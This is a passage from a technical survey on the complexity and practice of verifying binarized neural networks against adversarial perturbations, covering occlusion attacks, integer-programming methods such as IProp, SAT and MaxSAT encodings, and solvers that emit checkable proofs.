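For the formula with two variables and four clauses, ε is 4⁻⁴², or about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. For 100 variables and 430 clauses, writing ε down takes more than 540,000 bits. That length is polynomial in the size of the formula, so the reduction is valid, but no ordinary network stores such weights. Even storing the assignment alone requires more than double precision, which has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits.

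Hardness in this case requires the precision to grow, because a single input of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible values, and a program can try them all if b is constant. The depth must grow too, because a constant number of layers with four neurons each has a constant number of active/inactive combinations. Froese and colleagues had also proved NP-hardness for a single input and unlimited depth, using a similar digit code but wide layers.

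Verification is in P for ReLU networks with one neuron per layer, because such a network computes a monotone function with polynomially many linear pieces. When inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the complexity is open for networks with two or three neurons per layer.

### One grey value for a whole patch

Restricting the attacker can also make a BNN easy to verify, even if its layers are wide. *Occlusion* covers a rectangular patch of the image. If the attacker can choose each covered pixel separately, deciding whether a patch can change the class is NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta prove that verification takes polynomial time for *uniform occlusion*, where all the covered pixels have the same grey value.

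For a fixed patch position, the sum in each first-layer neuron is ac + q, where c is the patch's grey value, a is the total of the neuron's weights on the covered pixels, and q is the contribution of the other pixels and the bias. If a isn't zero, the neuron's output changes only at c = −q/a. The later layers receive only these outputs, so the class can change only at these values of c. A first layer of 500 neurons has at most 500 such values, which leave at most 501 intervals to test.

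Goyal and Dutta illustrate this with a network with six input pixels, four of them covered by a patch. The two first-layer sums are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are c = −1 and c = −1.5. With the weights they give, the network outputs class 3 below −1.5, class 1 from −1.5 up to −1, and class 3 again from −1. Some entries in their table are wrong, and it shows a different sequence. Testing only a very dark and a very light patch would miss class 1, so an algorithm has to test every interval.

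The algorithm as printed can miss an interval. It tests every breakpoint and one value slightly below the smallest, assuming that each breakpoint gives the same result as the interval to its right. This is false for a neuron whose sum falls as c rises. If the only first-layer sum is 100 − c, the neuron outputs +1 at both test values, 100 and 99.9, but −1 at every value above 100. Testing each breakpoint and one value inside each interval fixes the error. For 500 neurons, this takes at most 1,001 runs of the network per position.

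A patch of 5 × 5 pixels has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions in an MNIST image, so the repaired algorithm needs at most about 577,000 runs. For a network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons, that many runs would take roughly 800 billion additions and subtractions, which is less than 15 minutes of computing at a billion per second.

The number of layers hardly matters here, because a sign neuron can't create a new breakpoint from inputs that stay constant. ReLU layers can. For an input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs can compute

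2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into another copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten copies, with 20 ReLUs altogether, produce 1,024 pieces. A BNN with ten layers of two sign neurons and one input has at most three intervals. This difference is why a single real input is enough for NP-hardness in deep ReLU networks but not in BNNs.

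The same method works for other changes with only a few free values. Brightening the whole image adds the same value to every pixel, so it again gives at most 501 intervals, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of black or white. If the contrast can change as well, there are two free values, and each first-layer neuron changes sign along a line in the plane. The 500 lines create at most 125,251 regions, however many layers follow. An exact algorithm also has to test the boundaries between regions, because sign(0) = +1. The usual perturbation budget, however, leaves 784 free values in an MNIST image.

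## Integer programming on networks of 100 to 500 neurons per layer

An ordinary attack on a BNN can change hundreds of pixels independently, so the fast exact methods for restricted attackers don't apply. Researchers instead use general-purpose solvers. One common input format is the *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Khalil and colleagues wrote both the whole-network attack and the layer-target problem as MILPs and ran them on Gurobi, a commercial solver.

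### A neuron as two inequalities

In their program, every hidden neuron has a real variable a for its weighted sum and a binary variable h for its output, where h = 1 stands for +1 and h = 0 for −1. The next layer receives 2h − 1, which is again +1 or −1. Each neuron also needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a that hold for every image within the budget. Two constraints then link h to a:

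a ≤ U · h and a ≥ L · (1 − h).

When h = 1, the two constraints require a to lie between 0 and U, and when h = 0, they require it to lie between L and 0. A positive sum therefore forces h = 1, and a negative sum forces h = 0. Operations researchers call these *big-M constraints* because textbooks often write M for the large constant.

The remaining constraints define each sum in terms of the previous layer, limit each pixel's change to between −ε and ε, and keep each pixel's value between black and white. The objective is the target class's margin over the current class. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each gives a program with 200 binary variables.

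When the sum is exactly zero, both constraints allow either value of h, but the network outputs +1. The program's maximum can therefore be higher than any margin the network produces. A proof of robustness is still valid, because the program covers everything the network can do, but an attack must be confirmed by running the real network.

### What the relaxation loses

A MILP solver starts by dropping the whole-number restriction, so that each h can take any value from 0 to 1. The result is the *linear relaxation*, a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If this bound is zero or less, the solver has proved that no image within the budget gives the target class a higher score than the current class. Otherwise it picks an h with a fractional value and creates two smaller problems, or *nodes*, one with h = 0 and one with h = 1. It solves their relaxations, splits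 again where necessary, and discards every node whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. This method, *branch and bound*, is fast when the bounds are close to the true maximums, but when they are much too high, the solver can discard few nodes and may have to split a huge number of times.

Big-M constraints give poor bounds. The table shows the values of h that the relaxation allows for a neuron with L = −100 and U = 100.

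| Sum a | Correct h | Permitted values of h |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 to 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

When the sum is −1, the neuron should output 0. But the second constraint is then −1 ≥ −100(1 − h), so the relaxation allows h to be as high as 0.99.

The error gets worse in the next layer. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, all with these bounds, and every sum in the first layer lies between −50 and 50. The relaxation can then set every first-layer h to ½. This makes 2h − 1 equal 0, so every sum in the second layer is 0 and each second-layer neuron can take any value. The optimum of the relaxation is therefore the largest margin that any pattern in the last hidden layer could give, regardless of the image.

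Tighter bounds help, and in the first layer they follow from the image and the budget. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.01, a sum with weights of ±1 can change by at most 7.84. A neuron whose sum is 12 on the original image therefore outputs +1 for every image within the budget, and a constant can replace its binary variable. With ε = 0.02, the sum can change by up to 15.68, so the neuron's output may no longer be fixed. The real limits are somewhat smaller because a black pixel can't get darker. A small budget removes binary variables from the first layer, so the later layers receive fewer possible input patterns.

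Even these bounds leave the relaxation loose for the neurons that stay undecided. If a neuron's sum is 3 on the original image and can change by up to 7.84, its bounds are −4.84 and 10.84. At a sum of 3, the first constraint requires only h ≥ 3/10.84, or about 0.28, so the relaxation can set the neuron to ½ without changing any pixels.

### The whole network in one program

Khalil and colleagues tested the program on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. They trained networks of eight shapes on each collection. Five shapes had two hidden layers of 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 neurons each, and the three deeper shapes had three, four or five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The networks classified 90 to 95% of the MNIST test images correctly and 80 to 90% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Khalil and colleagues attacked 100 test images from each collection,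 always targeting the class with the second-highest score on the original image.

For two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, Gurobi took 27 seconds on average and found a proven optimum for every image. Doubling the width to 200 neurons at the same ε raised the average to 777 seconds, about 29 times as long. At larger ε, most runs reached the time limit, and Gurobi returned the best attack it had found without proving it optimal. Khalil and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weak relaxation. They also suspect that Gurobi's built-in methods for guessing good solutions don't suit neural networks.

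The paper describes a cutoff of 3 minutes for all methods but later refers to a limit of 1,800 seconds for the MILP. An average of 777 seconds is possible only with the longer limit. The attacks' success rates are harder to interpret because the MILP may have had ten times as long as the other methods.

### IProp

The whole-network program was too slow for larger networks, so Khalil and colleagues split it into single layers. Their algorithm, IProp (for "integer propagation"), works backwards from the output:

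1. Find the ideal values for the last hidden layer, the ones that would maximize the margin.
2. Run the current image through the network and note which neurons in that layer already have their ideal values. In the first round, this is the original image.
3. Choose a few of the other neurons at random and add them to the list of targets.
4. Solve the layer-target problem for the layer below. The solution becomes the target for the next layer down, and so on to the first hidden layer.
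5. Solve the pixel version of the problem to get a perturbation within the budget.
6. Run the perturbed image through the real network. If the margin has increased, keep the new image, and in either case return to step 2.

The first step, finding the ideal values for the last hidden layer, needs no solver. Suppose that this layer has four neurons with outputs of ±1, and that their weights are (+1, +1, −1, −1) into the target class and (−1, +1, +1, −1) into the current class. The margin, which is the target score minus the current score, is 2h₁ − 2h₃, so it is largest when the first neuron is +1 and the third is −1. The other two neurons don't affect the margin because they add the same amount to both scores.

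With a small budget, usually no image produces all the ideal values. If IProp aimed for all of them at once, its target at the pixels would be almost entirely out of range. It therefore adds only a few neurons per round, starting at 5% of the layer's width, and halves this number after every five rounds without progress. When several solutions in step 4 meet the same number of targets, the program picks the one that changes the fewest neurons from their current values, since the layers below can probably reach it more easily.

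Step 6 is necessary because each layer's problem maximizes the number of targets met without requiring all of them. A neuron that misses its target in an early layer changes the sums in every later layer, so the real margin can differ greatly from the planned one.

IProp can find an adversarial example but can never prove that none exists. A layer-target problem may have many optimal solutions, and the solver may return one that is impossible to reach from the pixels even when another is reachable. Solving every layer exactly therefore doesn't guarantee an exact solution for the network. If IProp fails on an image, the image may be robust, or the algorithm may have followed the wrong targets.

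### What took a few seconds

The claim that a solver finds the optimum "in a few seconds" refers to the single-layer problems in steps 4 and 5. Khalil and colleagues limited each of these runs to 10 seconds. They don't report how the times were distributed or how many runs reached the limit, so it is unclear whether the time rose steeply between 100 and 500 neurons. In the deeper networks, every layer had only 100 neurons.

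The problems that IProp creates also start close to a solution. In a layer of 100 neurons, the first round keeps the targets the current image already meets and adds five new ones. The current values one layer down miss only those five, so the solver begins at most five targets below the optimum. The preference for small changes also keeps the targets in lower layers near their current values. Layers built from MAX-SAT formulas have no known, nearly complete solution to start from. This difference may explain part of the speed, and it makes the timings weak evidence about layer-target problems with arbitrary targets.

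Each round still takes several solver runs. A network with five hidden layers needs four runs for the layer problems and one for the pixel problem. At three seconds per run, a round takes 15 seconds, so a 3-minute limit allows 12 rounds.

On small networks with small budgets, IProp changed the class almost as often as the full MILP did, and it remained usable on the larger ones. It also beat the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) for nearly all combinations of network and budget. FGSM moves every pixel slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the margin, and Khalil and colleagues used a version that repeats this step. A BNN's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they computed it on a substitute network that replaces the sign function's jump with a straight line between −1 and 1. In a plot for a small network, the substitute's scores behaved very differently from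 the real ones as one pixel changed.

FGSM is therefore a weak baseline on BNNs. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that gradients vanish in networks with low-precision weights, which makes these networks look more robust than they are. IProp's advantage over FGSM doesn't show that it would beat a gradient attack designed for BNNs. The two methods can also be combined, and starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM run could raise its success rate considerably.

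### Working forwards to a proof

In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) also work one layer at a time, but they start at the pixels and aim to prove robustness. Their basic MILP is similar to the 2018 one, with two improvements.

Kim and Luedtke remove the ambiguity at zero because sums of ±1 values come in steps of 2. If a neuron has an even number of inputs and no bias, its sum is even, so an output of −1 requires a sum of −2 or less. Earlier methods also solved a separate MILP for each wrong class, which meant nine for a digit classifier. Kim and Luedtke instead solve a single MILP with a binary variable for each wrong class. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and the solver chooses which. On their largest network, this change alone reduced the mean time from 2,852 to 711 seconds.

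The main contribution is to add constraints that tighten the relaxation. For each layer, the method keeps an *outer approximation*, a set that contains every pattern the layer can produce within the budget and possibly some that it can't. Any statement that holds for the whole set also holds for every pattern the layer can produce within the budget, so the solver can use it as a constraint.

The simplest statements fix the output of a single neuron. Kim and Luedtke mostly measure the budget in the L₁ norm, the total change over all pixels. With weights of ±1, a total change of ε moves each first-layer sum by at most ε, so a neuron whose sum is more than ε from its threshold can't change sign. These fixed neurons then help fix neurons in the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron has 100 inputs, of which 80 are fixed and contribute −26 in total. The other 20 can contribute at most +20,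 so the sum is never above −6 and this neuron is also fixed, at −1. These checks need only addition, not a solver.

The next type of constraint concerns pairs of neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same three inputs, and their weights are (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). Their sums are opposite and never zero, so they can't both output +1. The relaxation doesn't enforce this. When all three inputs are ½, Kim and Luedtke's basic constraints permit a value of 0.75 for both neurons, a total of 1.5. Adding the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the two neurons' values, excludes that solution.

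Each pair has four inequalities of this type, and each inequality is a clause with two literals. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. To test this inequality, a solver maximizes the first neuron's sum over the outer approximation of the layer below, while requiring the second neuron to output +1. If the maximum is below the first neuron's threshold, the inequality is valid.

These tests are much easier than the full problem because they contain no big-M constraints and involve a single layer. They are still NP-hard in general, because once the outer approximation contains constraints such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, maximizing a sum over it includes the stable-set problem. There can also be many tests, since a layer with 200 undecided neurons has 79,600 candidate inequalities.

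Kim and Luedtke avoid most of the work by keeping a collection of patterns known to be possible within the outer approximation. A candidate that contradicts one of these patterns can't pass the test, so they skip it. They try the most promising candidates first and stop after 100 failures in a row. They also omit pairs in the first hidden layer, where a single perturbation can usually push both neurons as far as the budget allows.

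### The 2025 experiment

The experiment used nine MNIST networks and ten images for each, one per digit. Each run was limited to 3,600 seconds on a desktop computer. Problems are easy when the perturbation budget ε is far too small, because robustness is quick to prove, or far too large, because an adversarial example is quick to find. Kim and Luedtke therefore searched for a suitable budget for each image in six attempts. They started at ε = 1 and doubled it after each proof of robustness. After the first failure, they tried values halfway between the largest budget they had verified and the smallest one they hadn't. An image might give the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5.

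The table compares the basic program, which already treats all classes together, with the full method, which adds both types of constraint. The numbers in brackets show how many runs reached the time limit.

| Hidden layers | Problems compared | Mean seconds, basic | Mean seconds, full method | Relaxation gap, basic | Relaxation gap, full method | Mean verified budget, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
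| 100-100 | 60 | 29.4 (0) | 7.0 (0) | 116% | 18% | 7.23 |
| 300-200 | 52 | 779.5 (10) | 62.7 (4) | 131% | 31% | 6.28 |
| 300-200-100 | 46 | 612.2 (13) | 56.3 (2) | 151% | 26% | 5.45 |
| 500-300-200-100 | 25 | 1,183.8 (11) | 68.3 (1) | 180% | 14% | 3.88 |

The means are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to very long runs than ordinary averages do. The *relaxation gap* is the relaxation's optimum minus the best real margin found, divided by the largest margin that any pattern in the last hidden layer could give. The relaxation's optimum can't exceed that largest margin, so a gap of 180% means the best real margin was very negative. On average, the correct class was far ahead even on the best image the solver found, while the relaxation still allowed a wrong class to win by a large margin.

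On the largest network, fixing neurons reduced the mean time to 276 seconds, but 9 of the 25 runs still reached the time limit. Adding the pair constraints eliminated all but one of these timeouts. Over all nine networks, the mean number of branch-and-bound nodes fell from about 9,200 to 78 with fixing and to 7 with both methods, because most of the work had moved into preparing the constraints.

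Each method runs its own search for budgets, and the table includes only the budgets that every variant of the program tried, which leaves 25 of a possible 60 problems for the largest network. The table omits large budgets that only the full method reached, so the full method's single timeout doesn't show how often it fails near its own limit.

The verified budgets are small. On the largest network they averaged 3.88, equivalent to just under four pixels changing completely from black to white, or nearly a hundred pixels changing by ten of the 255 grey levels. The true limit may be higher, because the search counts a timeout as a failure, just as it does an adversarial example. The older approach, which uses one MILP per class, verified an average budget of only 0.64 on the same ten images, so its result reflected the solver's limits more than the network's robustness.

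For the smallest network, the average budget of 7.23 does describe the network. All the methods reached this average, and the basic program never timed out on it, so every failure in its search was a real adversarial example.

### Budget, depth and formulation

All these networks have 100 to 500 neurons per layer, and the general problem is NP-hard for all of them in the same sense. But solving times differ by a factor of 100 or more, and the number of neurons explains only part of the variation.

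The basic program timed out more often as depth increased across three of Kim and Luedtke's networks that differ only by extra layers of 100 neurons at the end. It had no timeouts in 60 problems on the 200-100 network, 9 in 55 on the 200-100-100 network, and 12 in 52 on the 200-100-100-100 network, even though the average budget it could verify was smaller. Each layer adds another place where the relaxation can take halfway values.

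Verification time also depends on the form of the input. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2021), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, used similar big-M constraints for an MNIST network that takes black-and-white images as input. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.01 in the 2018 timings. The mean times were 0.22 and 0.19 seconds, and no run reached the 120-second limit. If the perturbation comes before the conversion to black and white, a pixel can flip only if its grey value is within ε of the threshold. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so few could flip. The network may also have been small, but Lazarus and Kochenderfer don't give its layer sizes. The binarized network was faster to verify than an ordinary network but less robust. For a change of 0.1, they could verify 88% of the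 images on the binarized network and 94% on the ordinary one, where verification took 5.5 seconds on average.

A tighter relaxation doesn't always save time. Kim and Luedtke also tested constraints that Han and Gómez derived in 2021, which are the tightest possible linear description of each neuron on its own. On a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, black-and-white images and a budget of two pixels, these constraints lowered the relaxation's optimum from 45.0 to 36.2, but the mean time rose from 29 to 1,348 seconds, and three of the ten images reached the time limit. The additional inequalities make every relaxation larger, and the tighter bound was still far from the true optimum.

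The value of a constraint also depends on how the budget measures distance. On the 200-100-100 network with a separate limit for each pixel, fixing neurons did not reduce the mean time, which was 99 seconds without it and 101 with it. Gurobi's own preprocessing probably finds the same fixed neurons when every pixel has its own bounds. With a Euclidean budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, fixing neurons reduced the mean time from 1,216 to 9 seconds and the number of search nodes from 9,844 to about one. On the same network, images and budgets, the solver finished 12 of the 22 problems without this step and all 22 with it.

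## SAT and MaxSAT solvers on binarized networks

Integer programming treats a binarized neuron as a sum compared with a threshold. A SAT solver accepts only true/false variables and clauses, so the neuron has to become a condition on how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights. For example, a neuron might output +1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is zero or more. If t of the three literals x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true, the sum is 2t − 3, as in the single-layer reduction, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of them are true.

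Every neuron with weights of ±1 has this "at least k of n" form, which solver researchers call a *cardinality constraint*. If t of the n inputs match the signs of their weights, the weighted sum is 2t − n, so a neuron with threshold C outputs +1 when t is at least k = (n + C)/2, rounded up. Batch normalization changes only C, and therefore k. When k = 1, the constraint is an ordinary clause. The hardness proofs use this special case to turn clauses into neurons. A SAT encoding does the reverse and has to handle any k.

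### Counting with clauses

Six clauses describe the three-input neuron with output y. Three of them, such as (¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂), require at least one true literal in every pair of input literals when y is true. The other three, such as (y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), make y true whenever any two input literals are true. Listing every group of literals is impractical for larger neurons, so practical encodings add auxiliary variables that represent a running count of the true literals.

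Narodytska and colleagues use *sequential counters*, which read the literals one at a time. The variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i literals are true. That happens if at least j of the first i − 1 were already true, or if at least j − 1 were and literal i is true as well. If x₁ is true and x₂ and x₃ are false, the counter holds these values:

| Literals read so far | At least 1 true | At least 2 true |
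|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | no |
| x₁, x₂ | yes | no |
| x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ | yes | yes |

The last cell is the neuron's output. Each cell is one variable, and about four clauses link it to its neighbours, so the size of the encoding grows in proportion to n times k.

A *totalizer* counts in a tree instead. It splits the literals into two halves, counts each half separately and merges the results. For example, if at least 3 literals in the left half and at least 2 in the right half are true, then at least 5 are true overall. Each pair of counts needs its own clauses, so the number of clauses grows like n², but the totalizer needs far fewer variables. The following sizes are for one neuron whose k is half the number of its inputs.

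| Encoding | 100 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all groups | no extra variables, 2 × 10²⁹ clauses | no extra variables, 6 × 10²³⁴ clauses |
| Sequential counter | 5,000 variables, 20,000 clauses | 307,000 variables, 1.2 million clauses |
| Totalizer | 670 variables, 11,000 clauses | 7,600 variables, 630,000 clauses |

The formula for a whole network joins one such block per neuron. Other clauses keep the pixel changes within the budget and require a wrong class to outscore the correct one. Comparing two class scores is also a cardinality constraint, because neurons with the same weight into both classes cancel out.

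### How a solver learns from conflicts

Modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver picks a variable and guesses its value. It then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, sets the remaining literal to true, and repeats until nothing more follows. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver traces which guesses caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

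Suppose that a formula contains the three-input neuron and the clause (¬x₂ ∨ x₃). The solver guesses that y is true and x₁ is false. At least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ must be true, so x₂ has to be true and x₃ false, which violates the clause. The solver learns (¬y ∨ x₁) and never again tries y true with x₁ false, whatever the values of the other variables. In a formula with a million variables, one short learned clause can rule out a large part of the search space. If the learned clauses lead to a contradiction without any guesses, the formula is unsatisfiable, which for a robustness question means that no adversarial example exists.

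### The first exact encoding

Narodytska and colleagues presented their formula as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. It is exact because it is satisfiable if and only if an adversarial example exists. (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently proposed another SAT encoding of BNNs at about the same time.)

Their test network converts each pixel to −1 or +1 and passes the result through hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. They trained it separately on MNIST, on rotated MNIST digits and on digits with photographic backgrounds, and chose 200 correctly classified images from each. The budget ε was 1, 3 or 5 grey levels per pixel, and each run was limited to 300 seconds.

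The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. Full sequential counters for the first layer alone could need about 60 million variables. The actual formulas are probably smaller because few pixels can cross their black/white threshold within the budget, and the rest become constants.

Narodytska and colleagues ran the SAT solver Glucose on the whole formula and also tried a *counterexample-guided* search, which splits the network after the first hidden layer. One solver proposes a pattern of first-layer outputs that some allowed image produces. A second solver checks whether the remaining layers misclassify this pattern. If they don't, the second solver finds a subset of the outputs whose values already guarantee the right class, and the first solver excludes every pattern with those values. If 20 of the 200 outputs are enough, one failed proposal eliminates up to 2¹⁸⁰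 patterns.

The table shows how many of the 200 images each method settled for ε = 1, 3 and 5. The integer program ran on SCIP, a non-commercial solver.

| Images | Integer program | SAT | Counterexample-guided SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 130, 148, 165 | 180, 187, 191 | 171, 181, 188 |
| Rotated digits | 125, 155, 170 | 179, 193, 196 | 197, 198, 198 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 143, 67, 70 | 191, 107, 104 | 191, 119, 116 |

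A larger budget made the first two collections easier, since adversarial examples became more common, but it made the third harder. At ε = 1, the SAT solver solved 191 images in the third collection and proved 138 of them robust. At ε = 3, it proved only 20 images robust, and 93 runs timed out.

This ranking is the opposite of what one would expect from the size of the formulas. The rotated digits produced the largest formulas, with about 7 million clauses on average, and the digits with photographic backgrounds produced the smallest, with about 3 million.

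### The smallest perturbation as a MAX-SAT optimum

A SAT solver determines whether an adversarial example exists for one chosen ε. In *BNN verification dataset for Max-SAT Evaluation 2020*, Sakai (2023) describes reformulating the problem as finding the smallest ε for which one exists and submitting the resulting formulas to the annual comparison of MaxSAT solvers. This encodes networks into MAX-SAT, the reverse of the reduction that proves the layer-target problem hard.

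Sakai's networks also convert each pixel to −1 or +1 first, with a different threshold for each pixel position. His formulas therefore leave out the grey values and have one variable for each converted pixel. He precomputes the smallest grey-level change that would flip each pixel. The hard clauses encode the network and rule out the correct class, and the soft clauses penalize the perturbation.

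To minimize the total change over all pixels, an encoding gives each pixel one soft clause that is satisfied if the pixel keeps its value, weighted by the change needed to flip it. The submitted instances instead minimize the largest change to any pixel, so their soft clauses penalize increases in the budget ε. Suppose the pixels need changes of 1, 2 or 4 grey levels to flip. Raising the budget from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of 1, from 1 to 2 adds another 1, and from 2 to 4 adds 2. A pixel that needs a change of 4 can flip only after all three increases, for a total penalty of 4, and all the other pixels can then flip at no further penalty. The minimum total penalty is therefore the smallest ε for which an adversarial example exists.

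Sakai submitted 60 instances, made from two images of each digit from each of the three collections that Narodytska and colleagues had used. An average instance had 1.8 million variables and 132 million clauses and took up 3.6 gigabytes. These averages match totalizers for hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons with all 784 pixels free to flip. By that calculation, about 95% of the clauses are used only to count pixels for the first hidden layer.

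The organizers used five of the 60 instances and allowed 3,600 seconds for each run. The table gives the solving times in seconds.

| Instance | maxino | maxino-pref | Pacose | UWrMaxSat | MaxHS | QMaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 271 | 402 | 648 | 992 | 141 |
| 2 | 278 | 280 | 1,101 | 796 | 1,734 | 1,729 |
| 3 | 367 | 367 | 222 | 658 | 1,007 | 705 |
| 4 | 84 | 85 | 348 | 588 | 1,084 | timeout |
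| 5 | 2,233 | 2,216 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Four other entries timed out on all five instances. No solver was fastest on every instance. QMaxSAT was fastest on the first by a wide margin but failed to finish the fourth, which maxino solved in 84 seconds. Sakai had expected MaxSAT solvers to handle only much smaller formulas.

The optima were 1 grey level for three instances, 2 for one and 4 for one, out of a possible 255. Sakai concludes that the networks are not robust at all. The way the pixels are converted to binary probably contributes to this. A pixel near the edge of the image is black in almost every training example, so training can put its threshold just above black, where a change of one grey level flips its binary value. The hardness proof for tiny perturbations uses the same weakness by placing every pixel exactly at its threshold.

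### Did the small optima make the instances easy?

MaxSAT solvers approach the minimum cost from above or below. *Solution-improving* search first finds any assignment that satisfies the hard clauses, here any adversarial image. It then calls the SAT solver repeatedly, each time requiring a lower cost, until no lower-cost assignment exists. *Core-guided* search first assumes that all the soft clauses hold. If that is impossible, the SAT solver returns a *core*, a set of soft clauses that can't all hold together. The search then allows one of them to fail, which raises the lower bound on the cost, and tries again. The first assignment it finds is optimal.

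For an instance with an optimum of 1, core-guided search may need only two calls. In the first, no pixel can change, so the network gives the right class and the solver quickly reports a core. In the second, every pixel can change by one grey level, and the solver finds an adversarial image. Pixels that need a larger change stay fixed, so many first-layer clauses no longer matter. The solver only has to prove robustness for the unchanged image. With an optimum of 4, any method has to prove that no adversarial example exists within 3 grey levels, which is a real verification problem.

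This suggests that the small optima made the instances easier, but Sakai didn't test that. The timings only partly support it. If his tables of times and optima list the instances in the same order, the one with an optimum of 4 was by far the slowest. But there are only five instances, and four entries timed out on all of them, including the three with an optimum of 1. The type of search doesn't explain the differences between entries either, since maxino and both RC2 entries are core-guided, but RC2 solved none of the five.

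### Neurons without clauses

In all these formulas, most of the clauses encode counting. Jia and Rinard (2020) avoid these clauses in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* by changing the solver. Their program MiniSatCS extends the SAT solver MiniSat to store each neuron as a single constraint and track how many of its literals are true and how many are false.

The solver can use these counts to infer the output from the inputs, or the remaining inputs from the output. In the three-input neuron, if two literals are true, y must be true, and if two are false, y must be false. If y is true and one literal is false, the other two must be true. Clause learning still works because the solver can express the reason for each conclusion as an ordinary clause.

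On one *convolutional network* for MNIST, which applies the same small groups of weights at many positions in the image, MiniSatCS took an average of 0.66 seconds on 40 test images. On the same task, MiniSat with sequential counters took 226 seconds, the general-purpose solver Z3 took 147, and RoundingSat, which works with linear inequalities over true/false variables, took 34. MiniSatCS was the fastest in all of Jia and Rinard's comparisons, by factors in mean time ranging from 1.35 to more than 5,000.

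They also compared their whole system with exact verification of real-valued networks of the same shape, using results published by Xiao and colleagues. The table covers the smaller of the two shapes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the budget is given as a fraction of each pixel's full range. The times include preparing the problem for the solver.

| Images and budget | Seconds, binarized | Seconds, real-valued | Proved robust, binarized | Proved robust, real-valued |
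|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 | 5.5 | 89% | 94% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 | 7.1 | 66% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 | 66 | 26% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 | 61 | 19% | 20% |

The binarized networks were hundreds to thousands of times faster to verify, although the real-valued times came from another paper rather than a rerun on the same computer. The binarized networks were also less robust in all four rows. The order reversed for the larger shape on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where 78% of images were proved robust for the binarized network and 60% for the real-valued one. But the real-valued verifier timed out on 24% of those images, so the real-valued network's true figure may be higher.

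Exact answers also showed how much a gradient attack can miss. On the binarized MNIST network in the second row, a strong attack with 100 gradient steps left 81% of the images correctly classified, but the solver proved that only 66% were robust.

### Checkable proofs

An adversarial image is easy to check, but when a solver reports that none exists, the result depends on the solver being correct. Verification programs have given wrong answers in competitions. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore built a solver that represents neurons directly and writes a proof. The proof lists each clause the solver derived and the constraints it follows from, and ends with a contradiction. A separate program checks every step, and Yang and colleagues proved mathematically that this program is correct, down to its machine code.

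The proofs stay short when the solver handles neurons natively. Suppose a neuron is true when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and the solver has already established that its output is false. Then x₁ and x₃ can't both be true, so the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) follows in one step. With a sequential counter, the proof would have to go through the auxiliary variables.

Their benchmark of 960 robustness problems comes from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The networks have one to three hidden layers of 20 to 200 neurons and take black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. The attacker can flip a few pixels. No adversarial example exists in 125 of the problems, and only these need a proof of unsatisfiability. Each program had 500 seconds.

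| Solver | Form of the neurons | Solved | Solved with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' solver | Native constraints | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly all of the problems, but its checker finished barely half of the proofs in time. On the problems that both could certify, solving and checking with native constraints was 9 times faster than with CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than with RoundingSat.

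The new solver was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS, which can't produce proofs. Both solved all 960 problems when neither had to write a proof, and the longest time on any problem was 75 seconds for the new solver and 309 for MiniSatCS. While developing the checker, Yang and colleagues found an error in their solver that made it derive false conclusions from some neurons. The error was hard to expose with ordinary testing.

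### Counting adversarial inputs

The other 835 problems each have an adversarial example, but a yes/no answer doesn't distinguish an image with one adversarial neighbour from one with millions. Baluta and colleagues proved that counting these neighbours exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula.

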